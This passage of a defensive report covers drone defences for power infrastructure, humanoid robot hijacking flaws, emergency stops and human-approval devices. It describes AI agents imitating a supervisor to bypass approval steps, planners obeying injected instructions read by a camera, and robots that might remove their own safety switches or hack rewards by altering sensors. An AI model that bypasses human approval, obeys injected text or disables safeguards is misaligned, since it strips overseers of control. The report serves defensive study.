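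The evidence is fairly good that a concrete shelter usually saves a transformer from a Shahed, though most of these claims come from people who ordered or paid for the shelters, and wartime secrecy prevents outsiders from checking them. Nobody has published how many sheltered and unsheltered transformers Russia hit, which would show how much the concrete helps. But the commission found that Level II works, and it had no reason to flatter the programme, since it accused the agency of overpaying.

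The evidence for shelters is weaker against missiles. Shmyhal argues that one shelter costs less than a single Patriot air defence missile, which he prices at about $3 million, and that stopping a ballistic missile heading for a transformer takes two or three Patriots (RBC-Ukraine). But Level II was never designed to survive a direct hit from a ballistic missile, so the shelter and the interceptors don't provide the same protection. Interceptors are also scarce. Ukraine shot down only 8% of Russia's ballistic missiles between September and November 2026, according to NV's *Ukraine intercepted only 8% of Russian ballistic missiles in recent months* (2026).

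One alternative is to bury the substations. Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine moves its power grid underground to shield it from Russian attacks* reports that Ukrenergo had moved one into an underground concrete bunker by February 2026 and was working on a second. IntelliNews' *Ukraine starts burying power substations ahead of a fourth winter of strikes* puts the cost at tens of millions of dollars per substation. A regional governor told Radio Svoboda that surface shelters can stop a Shahed, but that Russia will use heavier weapons once it sees that Shaheds don't work.

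Level II is probably more than enough against hijacked drones. A Shahed carries a large warhead, while most delivery and inspection drones are small and carry no explosives unless somebody loads them. A net or a wall of gabions might stop many of them. Stopping the much heavier cargo drones that the proposed American rules would allow would take stronger barriers.

A shelter also avoids the problem that made the key at Petro Rabigh ineffective, because nobody has to remember to lock it. A software update can't open it either.

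### What concrete can't cover

Concrete enclosures are practical for only a few compact, valuable machines. The head of the Agency for Restoration estimates that enclosing a large thermal power station would take about five years and require a structure like the one over the ruined reactor at Chornobyl. He calls this "absolutely unrealistic". Power companies therefore protect some equipment and try to repair the rest quickly.

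Power lines are even harder to protect. The engineer Ivan Hryhoruk told the Ukrainian site Texty that nobody can physically protect thousands of kilometres of line (Kurylenko, 2026). He recommends alternative routes for the current, stocks of spare parts and temporary towers that crews can put up within days. Nets help at the most important places. UNITED24 Media's *Kremlin Braces for Escalated Drone Strikes With Netting Around Moscow Power Substation* describes Russia's use of netting around substations in Moscow.

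Spare parts and alternative routes for power reduce what an attacker gains from each hit, although they don't stop any drones. They work equally well whether a pilot, an AI system or a preset program directed the attack. They would also help after a storm, which makes them easier to justify in a country at peace.

### Detection, jamming and interception

Active defence starts with detecting the drone. A radio receiver can pick up the signals between a drone and its pilot. Radar, cameras and microphones can detect a drone that transmits nothing, though a small one flying low is easy to confuse with a bird or lose behind a building.

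Jamming can then cut the pilot's link to the drone or drown out the satellite signals the drone uses to find its position. *Spoofing* sends false satellite signals so the drone miscalculates where it is. Ukrenergo spent 409 million hryvnias on electronic warfare equipment in 2024, about the price of three or four shelters, but by the end of that year only 10 of its 22 priority sites were fully equipped.

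The remaining option is to shoot the drone down or ram it. Missiles often cost far more than the drones they destroy, so Ukraine turned to *interceptor drones*, cheap aircraft that chase and destroy other drones. *A war of drones* (Harasym, Kelm and Holovinskyi, 2026) reports that interceptor flights rose by nearly 55% from February to March 2026, and that by May the interceptors had destroyed more than 3,500 Russian drones. The overall share of drones shot down rose from 80.2% in December 2025 to 90% in March, according to *As Russia breaks air attack record, Ukraine's interception rate climbs to 90%* (Kossov, 2026).

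Russia responded with jet-powered drones, launching about 350 in June and 1,500 in July. They fly at around 400 kilometres per hour, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ukrainian air defense intercepted more than 4,700 air targets in September* (2026). At that speed, a drone detected 20 kilometres away arrives in three minutes. Altman's *Russia's Jet-Powered Shahed Drones Are Quickly Evolving* (2026) reports that one of the new models also uses altitude to evade the cheap interceptors.

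In October Russia launched 6,473 Shahed-type drones, and Ukraine destroyed 4,859 of them, or 75%, according to the Armed Forces of Ukraine's *Ukrainian air defence neutralised over 4,800 russian Shahed drones in October* (2026). Ukraine destroyed 89% of the conventional Shaheds and 66% of the jet-powered ones. These rates imply that jet-powered drones made up about 60% of the launches but more than 80% of the drones that Ukraine failed to destroy.

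The interception rate for jet-powered drones has since improved. Ukraine shot down 77% of them in one week in late November (Vivdych (2026), in *Ukraine shot down 77% of Russia's jet Shaheds in a week*). On 6 December the commander-in-chief, Mykhailo Drapatyi, put the rate at 80% and said the remaining 20% was still "a bloody awful situation" (Fenbert (2026), in *Ukraine now shooting down 80% of Russia's jet-powered drones, Drapatyi says*).

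All these figures come from Ukraine, which has reason to make its defences look good. The earlier totals may not count the same kinds of drone as the later ones, and a drone that Ukraine didn't shoot down may have crashed or missed. But the military published the decline in autumn, which makes the later rise more believable.

Even when defenders stop most of the drones in a large attack, many can still get through. If 400 drones attack in one night and the defenders stop 90%, 40 still arrive. This is why the International Energy Agency (IEA) recommends combining air defence with nets and concrete.

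### Drones that guide themselves

Each of these defences exploits something about the drone. Some rely on a weakness that better software can remove.

| Defence | What it relies on | Against a drone that guides itself |
|---|---|---|
| Radio detection | The drone transmits | Fails if the drone stays silent |
| Jamming the pilot's link | A person steers by radio | Fails |
| Jamming or spoofing satellite signals | The drone navigates by satellite | Fails if the drone navigates by camera |
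| Radar, cameras and microphones | The drone is visible or audible | Still works |
| Guns, missiles and interceptor drones | Something can reach the drone in time | Still works, but less well if the drone is fast or manoeuvres |
| Nets and concrete | The drone has to hit something solid | Still works, unless the drone finds a gap or is too powerful |

Russia is already removing the weaknesses in the second and third rows. In September 2026, a monitoring channel claimed that the new Geran-5, a Russian relative of the Shahed, could steer by comparing the ground below with stored images. Ukrainian officials had not confirmed this when *Russia is launching a faster Geran-5 at Ukraine* (Zoria, 2026) reported it. By October, Serhii Beskrestnov, a technology adviser to Ukraine's president, was saying the same about both the Geran-4 and the Geran-5, according to *Russian Geran-4 and Geran-5 gain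 terrain-matching navigation* (NV, 2026). He also says that one version of the Geran-4 can recognise a target with its camera from kilometres away and steer towards it (24 Kanal, 2026).

A drone with both abilities needs no pilot or satellite signal after launch. Jammers could therefore lose much of their value within a few years, while concrete shelters would keep most of theirs. But a drone that can recognise equipment may be able to pick out whatever the shelters leave exposed. Hryhoruk says better optics have already made Russian drones more accurate against infrastructure.

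### Will autonomy defeat the defences?

Choussat (2026), a researcher at the US non-profit Center for AI Safety, argues in the online magazine AI Frontiers that present defences work largely because drones depend on human guidance, radio links and satellite positioning, and have to fly exposed for some distance. Up to three-quarters of some types never reach their targets. Armies now reward designers for removing these dependencies. Choussat expects the result to be cheap swarms of small drones that can find and attack people without a pilot, which he considers a new class of weapon of mass destruction.

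He also argues that the software for terrorism could be ready before the software for war. An army needs drones that can tell friend from foe and see through camouflage, which is difficult, but somebody who wants to kill civilians indiscriminately doesn't. Cities are also hard to defend, he argues, because they are large, crowded and full of obstacles. Nets have gaps, interceptors may not have a clear line of sight, and buildings shield drones from weapons that destroy electronics with a pulse of energy.

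The evidence from Ukraine supports him on jamming, but it does not show that autonomy is defeating the other defences. Conventional Shaheds already fly preset routes without a pilot, and Ukraine still destroyed 89% of them in October. The interception rate fell in 2026, mainly because Russia made its drones faster, then partly recovered within two months as Ukraine adapted. This looks more like each side gaining the advantage in turn than a steady decline of the defence.

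But Shaheds are poor stand-ins for the drones that worry Choussat. Shaheds are several metres long and usually fly far enough for radar operators to track them, whereas he is worried about drones that could fit in a hand. He accepts that interceptors can be worthwhile against Shaheds but argues that against tiny drones they are too expensive and too easy to evade. Ukraine's defence ministry says its forces also neutralised more than 48,000 small battlefield drones in September, but without the number launched, it is unclear whether that is a good result.

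The owner of a substation knows exactly which machines matter and can enclose them in concrete in advance, and a drone's intelligence doesn't help it get through concrete. Nobody can protect a city's inhabitants this way, so Choussat's conclusion is much stronger for crowds than for transformers. He also claims that such swarms are inevitable, but his evidence is mostly of separate abilities that different drones have shown. Somebody still has to combine them in a cheap, reliable machine, though he may be right that this is now a matter of years.

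Defenders can use the same technology. Euronews' *Ukraine improves drone interception rates despite Starlink disruptions* (2026) reports that interruptions to Starlink, a satellite internet service, threatened Ukraine's recent gains in drone interception. An interceptor that could find its own target would depend less on such a link and need less human approval. If a person has three minutes to detect a jet drone, identify it and send an interceptor, and a hundred drones arrive together, the army will want software to make most of those decisions. The need to protect sites from drones that operate without human control could lead armies to field more such drones themselves. A hijacker who took over the interceptors could disable the defence or use them to attack other aircraft.

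### What a site owner may legally do

Because Ukraine is at war, its armed forces shoot down drones over power stations without first checking whether it is legal. Power station owners in the United States and most of Europe have far fewer options for stopping drones.

American federal law treats a drone as an aircraft, so a refinery manager who shoots one down may be committing a serious crime. Federal law also bans private jammers, partly because they can disrupt emergency calls and the navigation of other aircraft. Congress has exempted certain federal agencies, and in December 2025 it gave similar powers to state and local police with the right training, but not to the companies that run power stations and refineries. An airport operator can't jam a drone over its own runway either, and usually has to stop flights and call the authorities.

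Rules in Europe vary by country, but governments generally allow only the police and armed forces to jam drones or shoot them down. British police can also order a person to land a drone, which is useful against a careless hobbyist but not against a drone that has no pilot or has been hijacked.

Owners on both continents can usually install cameras, keep spare equipment and, subject to planning and safety rules, put up nets or walls. They need legal advice before installing radio detectors, because some intercept private communications. Most of their lawful options would therefore still work against a self-guided drone. Airports benefit least, because they can't put nets over runways.

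## Humanoid robots: software flaws, stop buttons and self-changed batteries

A concrete wall can keep a robot away from an electrical transformer, but manufacturers want humanoid robots to work in the same rooms as people, so protection against a hijacked humanoid has to come mostly from the robot itself. In August 2026, security researcher Olivier Laflamme published flaws in one model that could have let a stranger standing nearby take it over.

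### Taking over a G1 from across the room

The G1, made by the Chinese company Unitree, costs about $20,000 and weighs about 90 pounds. Laflamme found two ways to gain full control of the G1 EDU, which Unitree lists as a separate model. One worked from Bluetooth range without a password or *pairing*, the step in which two devices agree to connect. The other worked over a network. Both gave the attacker control of the computer that moves the robot, according to The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026).

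Laflamme, quoted by Paganini (2026) in *Hack One Robot, Reach the Next*, explains that an attacker could spy through the robot's camera and microphone, tamper with its movement software or turn off its collision detection. Laflamme adds that a robot this heavy could do serious damage if it ran into a child.

The Bluetooth attack relied partly on the same kind of mistake that exposed the DJI vacuums. Each G1 has a secret key, and Unitree's cloud service would give a robot's key to anyone with a Unitree account, without checking that they owned the robot. A hijacked G1 could also attack other G1s within Bluetooth range. Laflamme tried this with only two robots in one room, so it is unclear how far an attack would spread through a warehouse with dozens of them.

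Both flaws affect firmware up to and including version 1.5.2, according to two records from Spain's national cybersecurity agency, INCIBE's *CVE-2026-76640* (2026) and *CVE-2026-76639* (2026). Unitree added the missing ownership check in July, before Laflamme published. This blocks the attack he demonstrated unless the attacker already has the robot's key or an account linked to it. The faults in the robot's own software took longer to fix. According to Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026), Unitree released firmware 1.5.5.0 on 1 September, which reportedly blocks the Bluetooth attack, though Laflamme has not checked it himself. Nobody has confirmed whether Unitree's other models have the same flaws.

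Laflamme praised Unitree's security team, and the company paid him a reward. But IEEE RAS's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* (2025), about an earlier flaw, criticised robot companies for barely discussing security in public.

### Which human step would have helped

A start button would have protected a G1 that was off, but not one that was already running, such as a robot greeting visitors in a lobby.

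Requiring a person at set-up would have helped more than requiring one at every start. The Bluetooth attack began with the kind of set-up messages an owner sends when connecting the robot to Wi-Fi, which most owners rarely need to do. If the robot's Bluetooth radio had power only while somebody held down a button on its body, a stranger across the room could not have sent those messages. Holding the button would take the owner a minute now and then, far less time than a control on every start. However, the button would not block the attack over a network, and owners who also used Bluetooth for everyday control would soon find a way to keep it pressed.

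A switch that cuts power to the motors would have let a bystander stop the robot, though it would not have kept the attacker out. Laflamme's attacks took over the computer that controls movement, so a stop command sent through that computer might have had no effect. To press the switch, however, the bystander would have had to come within reach of the robot's arms.

Attackers can exploit most known flaws in robots without touching the machine. On 2 December the Robotic Hacking Community, a group linked to the hacker conference DEF CON, launched a database of published weaknesses in robots, drones and their AI software. Modern Robotics & A.I. reports that, of 1,134 weaknesses the group assessed, an attacker could exploit 897 over a network or from nearby, and only eight required touching the hardware. These figures probably understate physical weaknesses, because researchers can look for remote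 ones without buying and dismantling a robot. But they suggest that requiring a physical step would obstruct most attackers, provided software couldn't bypass it.

Physical controls are also useful because manufacturers are slow to repair software, and a switch in the power path works even when the software is still flawed. The group found evidence of a fix for only about half of the 255 weaknesses specific to robots, compared with 90% of those in AI software.

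### Signed software and power cut-offs

Researchers have studied hijacking less than accidents. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies and found that most concerned physical safety, such as avoiding collisions, and fewer covered cybersecurity.

The most detailed survey of humanoid security is by Surve, Shabtai and Elovici (2025), in *SoK*. They sort 39 kinds of attack and 35 defences into seven layers, from the robot's hardware, through its sensors and software, to its conversations with people. An attack on one layer can spread to the others. For example, false sensor readings can disrupt the program that keeps the robot balanced. A human-activation control in the power path belongs to the hardware layer, which they found to be consistently weak.

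One hardware defence is *secure boot*. When the robot starts, a chip checks the digital signature on its software and runs the software only if the signature is valid. This would not have kept Laflamme out, because he took over software that was already running, but it could have stopped altered software from running after a restart. If hijacked robots can attack nearby robots, though, the owner would have to switch them all off before restarting any, and then install the fix before another attacker came within range.

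The signature also has to be hard to forge. According to NIST's *CVE-2026-1442* (2026), an entry in a US government database, an attacker could alter a firmware update for a Unitree robot and the robot would still accept it. The flaw appeared to affect every model Unitree offered in February 2026. Unitree had encrypted its updates, but attackers could obtain the key material. With a proper digital signature, the manufacturer keeps the signing key offline and the robot contains only the key for checking signatures, so taking a robot apart doesn't help an attacker forge an update.

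The survey also recommends power cut-offs, meaning fuses and heavy-duty switches that disconnect the battery when too much current flows. These keep an electrical fault from spreading, but they would not stop a hijacked robot from walking towards someone, because walking draws a normal current. However, a designer could connect a red button to the same heavy-duty switch to let a bystander cut the power, at little extra cost.

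### How the survey scores robots

Surve and colleagues also give each of three robots a security score. They multiply each attack's likelihood by its impact to get its severity, then estimate how much of the attack each defence would block. They treat the defences as independent, so if two defences each block half of an attack, a quarter of it gets through and their combined coverage is 75%. Each robot's score is its average coverage across the attacks, weighted by severity.

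Digit, a warehouse humanoid from the American company Agility Robotics, scored 79.5%. The G1 EDU scored 48.9%, and Pepper, a robot that SoftBank designed to interact with people, scored 39.9%.

The researchers worked from datasheets and other public documents and did not try to break into the robots. The assumption of independence probably makes the scores too high, because an attacker who controls the main computer can turn off every defence that runs on it. If both defences in the example ran on that computer, their coverage would fall from 75% to zero. The survey correctly listed unauthorised access among the G1 EDU's main weaknesses before Laflamme published his attacks. It is more useful for finding such weaknesses in one robot than for choosing between robots, and the researchers caution against comparing robots with very different abilities.

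### Cutting the power makes a walking robot fall

An industrial arm with good brakes is usually safe without power, but a humanoid on two legs stays upright only because its computer keeps adjusting its motors. Surve and colleagues cite an experiment in which small delays in a research robot's balance program, which ran 1,000 times a second, made the robot fall.

When someone presses a humanoid's stop button, the robot may fall, and the fall may be more dangerous than whatever made them press it, according to Machine Design's *Beyond the Collision*. *A Pathway Study for Future Humanoid Standards* (Prather and Keller, 2025), a report from a study group of the engineering association IEEE, gives the average humanoid's height as 163 centimetres and its weight as 66 kilograms. If a pole of that height toppled, its top would hit the floor at about seven metres per second. A robot whose knees give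 way would land less hard, but it could still trap a pet, a toddler or an elderly person underneath. Some humanoids now approach 200 pounds (about 90 kilograms), although manufacturers told the Wall Street Journal they knew of no serious injuries or deaths, according to Humanoid.guide's *Humanoid safety risks draw scrutiny as robots get heavier*.

The *Emergency Halt Procedure* in the manual for Kangaroo, a two-legged robot, explains that the emergency stop immediately cuts power to all the motors, so the legs go limp and the robot collapses. Staff must support it with a crane or similar device before restarting it. This is a strong control against a hijacker and is reasonable in a laboratory where people know to stand clear, but it would be much less suitable in a nursing home.

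The main alternative is a *Category 1 stop*, which keeps the motors powered until the machine comes to rest, then cuts the power, as Automation World's *Agility Robotics' Digit Shows Promise in Line-Side Operations* explains. A humanoid could use that time to stand still or kneel.

Agility Robotics' *Built for the Real World* recounts that the third generation of Digit at first had only a remote emergency stop. The company then added a safety controller outside the robot, but Digit would fall if it had trouble communicating with the controller. Later versions carry a safety controller on board that can intervene when the main control system has a bug or makes a bad decision, and these versions come to a controlled stop if communication fails.

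The controlled stop is vulnerable to hijacking because software has to keep the robot balanced while it stops. If that software runs on the main computer, the hijacker can override the stop request and keep the robot walking. A separate safety controller helps only if it can bring the robot to rest by itself and the hijacker can't reprogram it.

The stop button could signal the robot to kneel and also start a timer on a separate circuit, which would cut the motor power after two seconds whatever the software did. In an ordinary emergency, the robot would be down before the power went off. A hijacked robot could cover another three metres at a brisk walk before falling. That could still injure someone, but it would be much better than leaving the hijacker in control.

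In the Oxford Martin School article cited earlier, the researcher Fazl Barez proposes safety layers that work even when the AI is wrong, including a physical emergency brake. Such a brake is easiest to use on a robot that can stand without power. Some humanoids have a wheeled base instead of legs, and if the base is wide and heavy enough, a bystander can switch off the motors without making the robot fall. Buyers who don't need a robot to climb stairs could avoid much of the problem by choosing a wheeled model.

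In addition to stops, Agility has relied on physical barriers, and every Digit it has deployed works behind them. The company says its next model will use onboard sensors and computing to detect people, so that it can work in the same space at a safe distance from them. This would make the robot much more useful, but it would replace a physical barrier, which a hijacker cannot reprogram, with a system that depends on software.

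### Wireless stop buttons

In 2025 Agility added a stop button to Digit's body and another to a wireless pendant, according to Robotics & Automation News (2025). Kangaroo also has a stop button on the robot and one on a wireless remote. Other manufacturers may be further behind. Tech Briefs' *Safety in Motion* reports that Melonee Wise, then Agility's chief product officer, told an industry audience that humanoids lacked even "that easy big red button e-stop capability". Agility had a commercial reason to say so, since its own robot had the button.

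A wireless stop button lets a worker stop a hijacked robot without going near its arms, but passers-by won't have one. A robot that works among the public therefore also needs a stop button on its body.

Attackers can also target the wireless link. Researchers found that anyone on the internal Wi-Fi of the Vision 60, a four-legged robot used by armed forces, could steer it and trigger its emergency stop without logging in. Another flaw could let an attacker cut off the real operator and keep them from regaining control. Modern Robotics & A.I. reported in December that no fix was available.

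A stop button that shares a link with the steering commands can fail just when its owner needs it. It is safer to give the button its own radio link to the safety controller, which stops the robot if the button's signal drops out.

### The unfinished standard for balancing robots

The existing standard for industrial robots does not adequately cover machines that can fall over. A new standard, ISO 25785-1, will cover industrial robots that need active control to stay balanced, including humanoids, four-legged robots and some wheeled ones. By mid-2026 it had reached the committee draft stage, in which national experts comment on the text, according to ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*. Novanta, a supplier in the working group, says in *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built* (2026) that work began in July 2025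 on a three-year timeline, so the standard should appear around mid-2028 if the committee keeps to its schedule.

The Information reports that roboticists are divided over how strict the standards should be. Novanta says the standards group wants to specify safe outcomes and let manufacturers choose how to achieve them. That would let a fast-moving industry try different ways of stopping a robot, but it might also allow a stop mechanism that depends entirely on the main computer.

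The draft applies only to workplaces that exclude the public or restrict public access. It doesn't cover household robots or robots that a person steers continuously. It covers intended use and misuse that a manufacturer can reasonably foresee. Its published summary doesn't mention hijacking, but after the flaws in the G1, a manufacturer could hardly argue that hijacking is unforeseeable.

### Robots that change their own batteries

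A robot's battery normally limits how long a hijacker can use it, but Digit can dock with its charger by itself. Its battery lasts up to four hours, so if a person had to plug it in, a hijacked Digit would stop within that time unless somebody recharged it without noticing the hijacking.

The Walker S2, which the Chinese manufacturer UBTech introduced in 2025, removes a used battery from its own back and inserts a charged one. UBTech says the exchange takes about three minutes and that the robot stays on throughout. Factory owners will like this because the robot can work almost around the clock. It also means that nobody has to go to the robot to change its battery.

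Owners could keep a person involved by locking up the charged batteries. At the start of each shift, a worker would open a cabinet and put out only enough batteries for that shift. A hijacker could not use the robots for long after the shift ended, because the batteries would run out whatever the software did. One person could supply a hundred robots this way, with much less work than pressing a hundred start buttons every hour. The chargers would need similar protection, and the cabinet would have to be too strong for the robots to force open.

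### When a robot can press the button

Robots are becoming able to do the physical steps that owners might require a person to do. Prather and Keller write that humanoids can increasingly perform the tasks people want from them, and that the open question is whether they can do so safely and predictably. A robot that can change its own battery may also be able to press a start button or turn a key.

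A factory can't accept a robot that fails half the time, but a hijacker with a whole night to start a machine can use one, because the robot can keep trying. If each attempt to press a button had an independent 50% chance of success, the robot would have about an 88% chance of succeeding at least once in three attempts.

This weakens the main advantage of physical controls, which is that a remote hijacker needs a person beside every machine. Pressing the buttons on 10,000 delivery robots would take one person 56 hours, but ten hijacked humanoids working at the same speed could do it in under six. They could also fit batteries to stored drones or turn keys left in their locks. A company that buys a few humanoids to save its workers the morning round of the depot would give a hijacker the means to do this.

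Once such robots are in the building, a button press no longer proves that a person pushed the button. A robot could also hold down a factory enabling switch or press a copied fingerprint to a reader. Moving the buttons to another room may not help much, because a humanoid could enter most rooms with a door handle. Prather and Keller point out that the appeal of humanoids is that they can use human tools and move through human spaces.

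Robots may also persuade people to do things for them. In one study cited by Surve and colleagues, Pepper got into secure areas by following people through doors, and it persuaded every participant to plug in an unknown USB device. Another robot led people to gamble away their winnings. These were experiments, and workers with security training might be more cautious. But a worker may not question a request from the company's own robot to start thirty machines, even if they would question it coming from a stranger.

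Owners could keep humanoids out of rooms where people activate other machines by fitting doors that the robots can't unlock. They could also require each task to be approved with a signature on a separate device that no robot can reach. Both measures work only if robots have no access to the rooms, keys or devices, so a company would have to refuse access even when granting it would save time.

### Robots that alter themselves

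Alt and colleagues, the founders of the robot safety laboratory Convergent Robotics, think advanced robots could go further and modify their own bodies. An AI system that runs on a robot and can physically reach its own hardware might remove a safety device, which would make the robot's safeguards much harder to secure. They also worry about *reward hacking*, in which an AI system scores well without doing what its designers wanted. A robot might do this by changing its own sensors. In the extreme case, robots could build and maintain other robots, including copies of themselves.

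Their argument applies mainly to safeguards in hardware. The G1's collision detection is software, so a hijacker doesn't need hands to turn it off. If engineers respond by putting a switch in the power path, the hijacker has to get someone or something to bypass it physically, and the robot might be able to do that with its own hands. Whether a robot can take a control apart therefore matters more when the control resists attacks on software.

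Alt and colleagues give no example of a robot removing its own safeguards, and doing so would probably be difficult for present robots. Prather and Keller say that humanoids are still far less dexterous than a human hand. The robot would also need the right tools, knowledge of its wiring and enough time without anyone noticing. But a Walker S2 already opens its body and disconnects a battery as part of its normal work. Putting the switch on a robot's back, where it can't reach, would not protect a fleet, because a second robot could easily reach it.

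A robot could do this without hostile goals of its own. A hijacker could order it to, or an AI system trying to finish a job might treat a faulty safety switch as an obstacle. Some workers already disable machine guards to save time, and some may ask robots to do it for them.

Tamper-resistant design can make a power switch harder to bypass. One defence in the survey by Surve and colleagues is a mesh of fine conductive tracks around a circuit. Drilling or cutting through the mesh changes its electrical resistance, which triggers a shutdown. A designer could put the power switch and the electronics that drive the motors inside the same mesh, so that nobody could easily bypass one without damaging the other.

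However, a robot that shuts down while walking may fall on someone, and a vandal with a drill could disable it. It would be safer for the robot to kneel before shutting down, with a timer to cut the power if it did not, and to stay off until a technician had inspected it. Even then, tamper resistance mostly delays attackers, because someone with a workshop and several identical robots can practise on some of them before attacking the rest. Owners would still need to notice that a robot was missing or had been in the workshop all night.

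Technicians also need a way to open the enclosure for repairs. If robots take over maintenance, a company will be tempted to let them open it too, and they could then remove the switch with the company's permission. The company could instead let robots replace worn joints and batteries but reserve work on the safety switch for people. Since the switch should rarely need repair, this would take far less labour than requiring a person at every start, and it would keep robots from handling the part that protects against hijacked robots.

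## Approval on a separate device, and the person who gives it

If robots could press a machine's activation button, its owner can instead require a digital approval that only one person's device can produce. The person reads the request on that device and confirms it, and the machine checks the approval before it acts. A good design can make this work even if an AI system controls every other computer between the person and the machine, but it is much harder to get the person to think before confirming.

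### A robot asks to enter a pump room

Suppose a waterworks keeps its pump rooms locked, and an inspection robot needs to enter one to look for a leak. The shift supervisor carries a trusted device, which generated a pair of linked numbers during set-up. One, the *private key*, never leaves the device. A technician stored the other, the *public key*, in the door's controller.

Robot 12's computer sends a request to enter pump room 3 between 14:00 and 14:20, for inspection only. The door controller adds a number it has never used before and sends the request to the supervisor's device. She reads it on the device's screen and confirms with a button or a fingerprint. The device then uses its private key to calculate a *digital signature* for that exact request. The door controller checks the signature with the device's public key and opens the door only if the signature matches the request,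 the current time is within the approved period and nobody has used the number already.

If a hijacker changes "pump room 3" to "pump room 4", the signature no longer matches. Resending yesterday's approval also fails, because it has expired and its number has already been used. The hijacker can still block the messages, but then the door stays shut.

As with a start button, the check should not run only on the robot's main computer. A separate processor in the robot's power path could keep the motors off until it receives a valid signature, but it can't detect which room the robot enters unless it has its own way of finding the robot's position. The door controller can enforce this permission more effectively. But it can't control what the robot does inside, so if the permission is for inspection only, the valves need their own protection.

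### Why the supervisor's computer isn't enough

Breckenridge, Vilardell and colleagues (2026) prove in *I-HITL* that approval on a supervisor's desktop computer can't be made secure if an AI controls the computer and every message between the supervisor and the door controller passes through it. A company might prefer desktop approval to save money on devices.

The argument is that the AI can run an imitation of the supervisor that always answers yes. The door controller then receives exactly the messages it would have received if the real supervisor had approved, so it can't detect the substitution. She may never see the request.

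The proof assumes that she and the door controller share no secret at the start, but giving them one would not help much. If she types a password into the computer, the AI can read it and reuse it. If she types a single-use code from a printed list, the AI can show her a harmless request and attach her code to a different one.

At least one trusted party therefore has to be out of the AI's reach. It doesn't have to be electronic, and Breckenridge and colleagues give a bank branch as an example. They also found that AI agents could get past the human-approval steps in several existing products.

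### What the device needs

The device needs a display that the AI can't alter. Otherwise the supervisor might read "inspect pump room 3" while the device signs "open the main valve". Many USB security keys have no screen, so a person who touches one relies on the computer to describe what they are approving.

The approval device also needs an input that the AI can't operate, or the AI could confirm its own requests. An ordinary phone touchscreen isn't good enough, because software made for disabled users can tap buttons in other apps, and AI agents on phones often use the same software.

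Nobody should be able to copy the private key, since anyone with a copy can sign requests without the supervisor. The door controller also needs attestation of the device and its keys, because otherwise an AI already in the network during set-up could register a key of its own. A certificate from the device's manufacturer can show that a genuine device generated the key and won't release it.

These requirements allow some variation. A device with a private screen but no safe button could display the request and a fresh code. The supervisor would approve by typing the code into her ordinary computer. The AI could read the code as she typed, but the device would accept it only for the request she had just seen.

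Breckenridge and colleagues also ask what happens if the supervisor wants to avoid the work and let an AI approve requests for her. They call a design *strong* if it prevents this and *weak* if it works only when she is honest. The difference matters for robots because their owners have a reason to automate approvals.

| Device | Main limitation | Secure if the user is honest? | Secure if the user wants an AI to approve? |
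|---|---|---|---|
| Code sent by text message or email | An AI may be able to read the code | No | No |
| USB security key without a screen | The user can't see what they are approving | No | No |
| Bank card reader with a keypad | The user can leave the card in a connected reader and share the PIN | Yes | No |
| Phone with the Countersign app | Depends on the phone's operating system | Yes | Yes |
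| Ledger hardware wallet with the Countersign app | The user has to buy a separate device | Yes | Yes |

Countersign, the team's prototype, runs on Android phones, iPhones and Ledger wallets, which are small devices with their own screens that people use to protect cryptocurrency. Its core has about 1,000 lines of code on the server and 150 in each app. The team tested it from request to verified signature on one device of each kind.

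On an Android phone, secure hardware uses the private key only after a fresh biometric match. But the hardware can't detect what was on the screen when the supervisor touched the sensor, so Countersign relies on an intact operating system to link her approval to the request she saw. Google once offered a way to display the request from the secure hardware, but dropped it because few developers used it and it was expensive to maintain. The iPhone version requires more trust in the phone, because the server can't check whether someone has removed its built-in restrictions. A Ledger wallet avoids both problems but doesn't check who presses the button.

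The researchers assume that an AI can't physically touch the device. They accept that a determined user could set up a machine to operate it, but consider having to do so a significant barrier. It is less of a barrier in a building full of humanoid robots. A robot could pick up a Ledger wallet, read its screen and press both buttons, and the signature would be valid. A phone that requires a fingerprint is harder for a robot to use, though someone could give the robot a copied fingertip. The device therefore has to stay with its owner or in a place that robots can't enter.

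### One signature for a whole mission

If a supervisor had to sign every movement of an inspection robot, using it would save her little work. *AuthGuard-R* (Chepuri and Srivastava, 2026) proposes that she sign a *mission* once, after which a program checks each action against it. The mission lists the robot, the permitted actions, objects and areas, limits such as speed, and an expiry time.

In one example, a hospital robot has orders to take medicine to Station 101. On the way, its camera reads a notice saying that Station 101 is closed and all packages should go to Station 103. The AI that plans the robot's route may treat the notice as an instruction. A check for physical safety would find nothing wrong, because the route to Station 103 is just as safe. AuthGuard-R rejects the change because Station 103 isn't in the signed mission, and text seen by a camera can't alter the mission. If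 Station 101 really is closed, an authorised person has to sign a new mission.

This would also catch the hijacked delivery robot with the false address, provided the worker had signed the right address on a trusted device.

Chepuri and Srivastava first tested 11 unauthorised but physically harmless actions they had written themselves. A safety check alone allowed all 11. Adding AuthGuard-R blocked all of them and still permitted seven legitimate actions. They then ran 240 trials using false instructions to try to mislead an AI planner. Claude Haiku 4.5 followed the instructions in 23 of its 120 trials and Qwen2.5 7B in 86 of 120. AuthGuard-R rejected all 109 of the resulting actions.

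The program only has to compare "Room 103" with "Room 101", so its perfect score is less impressive than it looks. This simplicity is also the design's main attraction, because the planner's persuasiveness and intelligence don't affect the comparison. But the trials used neither a physical robot nor a simulator, and they couldn't show whether busy people would write good missions. In one early run, the researchers forgot to specify that the robot could return to base only when its battery was low. An attack sent the robot back when its battery wasn't low, and the program allowed this because the signed mission permitted it.

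Chepuri and Srivastava also assume that the attacker can't change the checking program, its clock, the robot's position estimate or the motor controller. If the robot is in Room 103 but its position system reports Room 101, the program will approve the wrong delivery. The program should therefore run on hardware separate from the robot's main computer, with its own position sensor.

### Tying a face to a permission

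An AI agent that manages a waterworks may divide a job among other agents, each controlling a different machine. After several rounds of delegation, it may be impossible to tell who authorised the last one. *Binding Biometrics with AI Agent Identifiers for Delegation of Authority* (Benjamin, Jain and Nandakumar, 2026) describes a system, BIND, that ties each agent's permission to a person's face.

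Software converts a new picture of the supervisor into a string of bits, which never exactly matches her stored record. It also encrypts the agent's identity and permitted scope, and adds extra bits that a decoder can later use to correct errors. BIND then combines the two strings so that neither can be read on its own, and the agent carries the result as a token.

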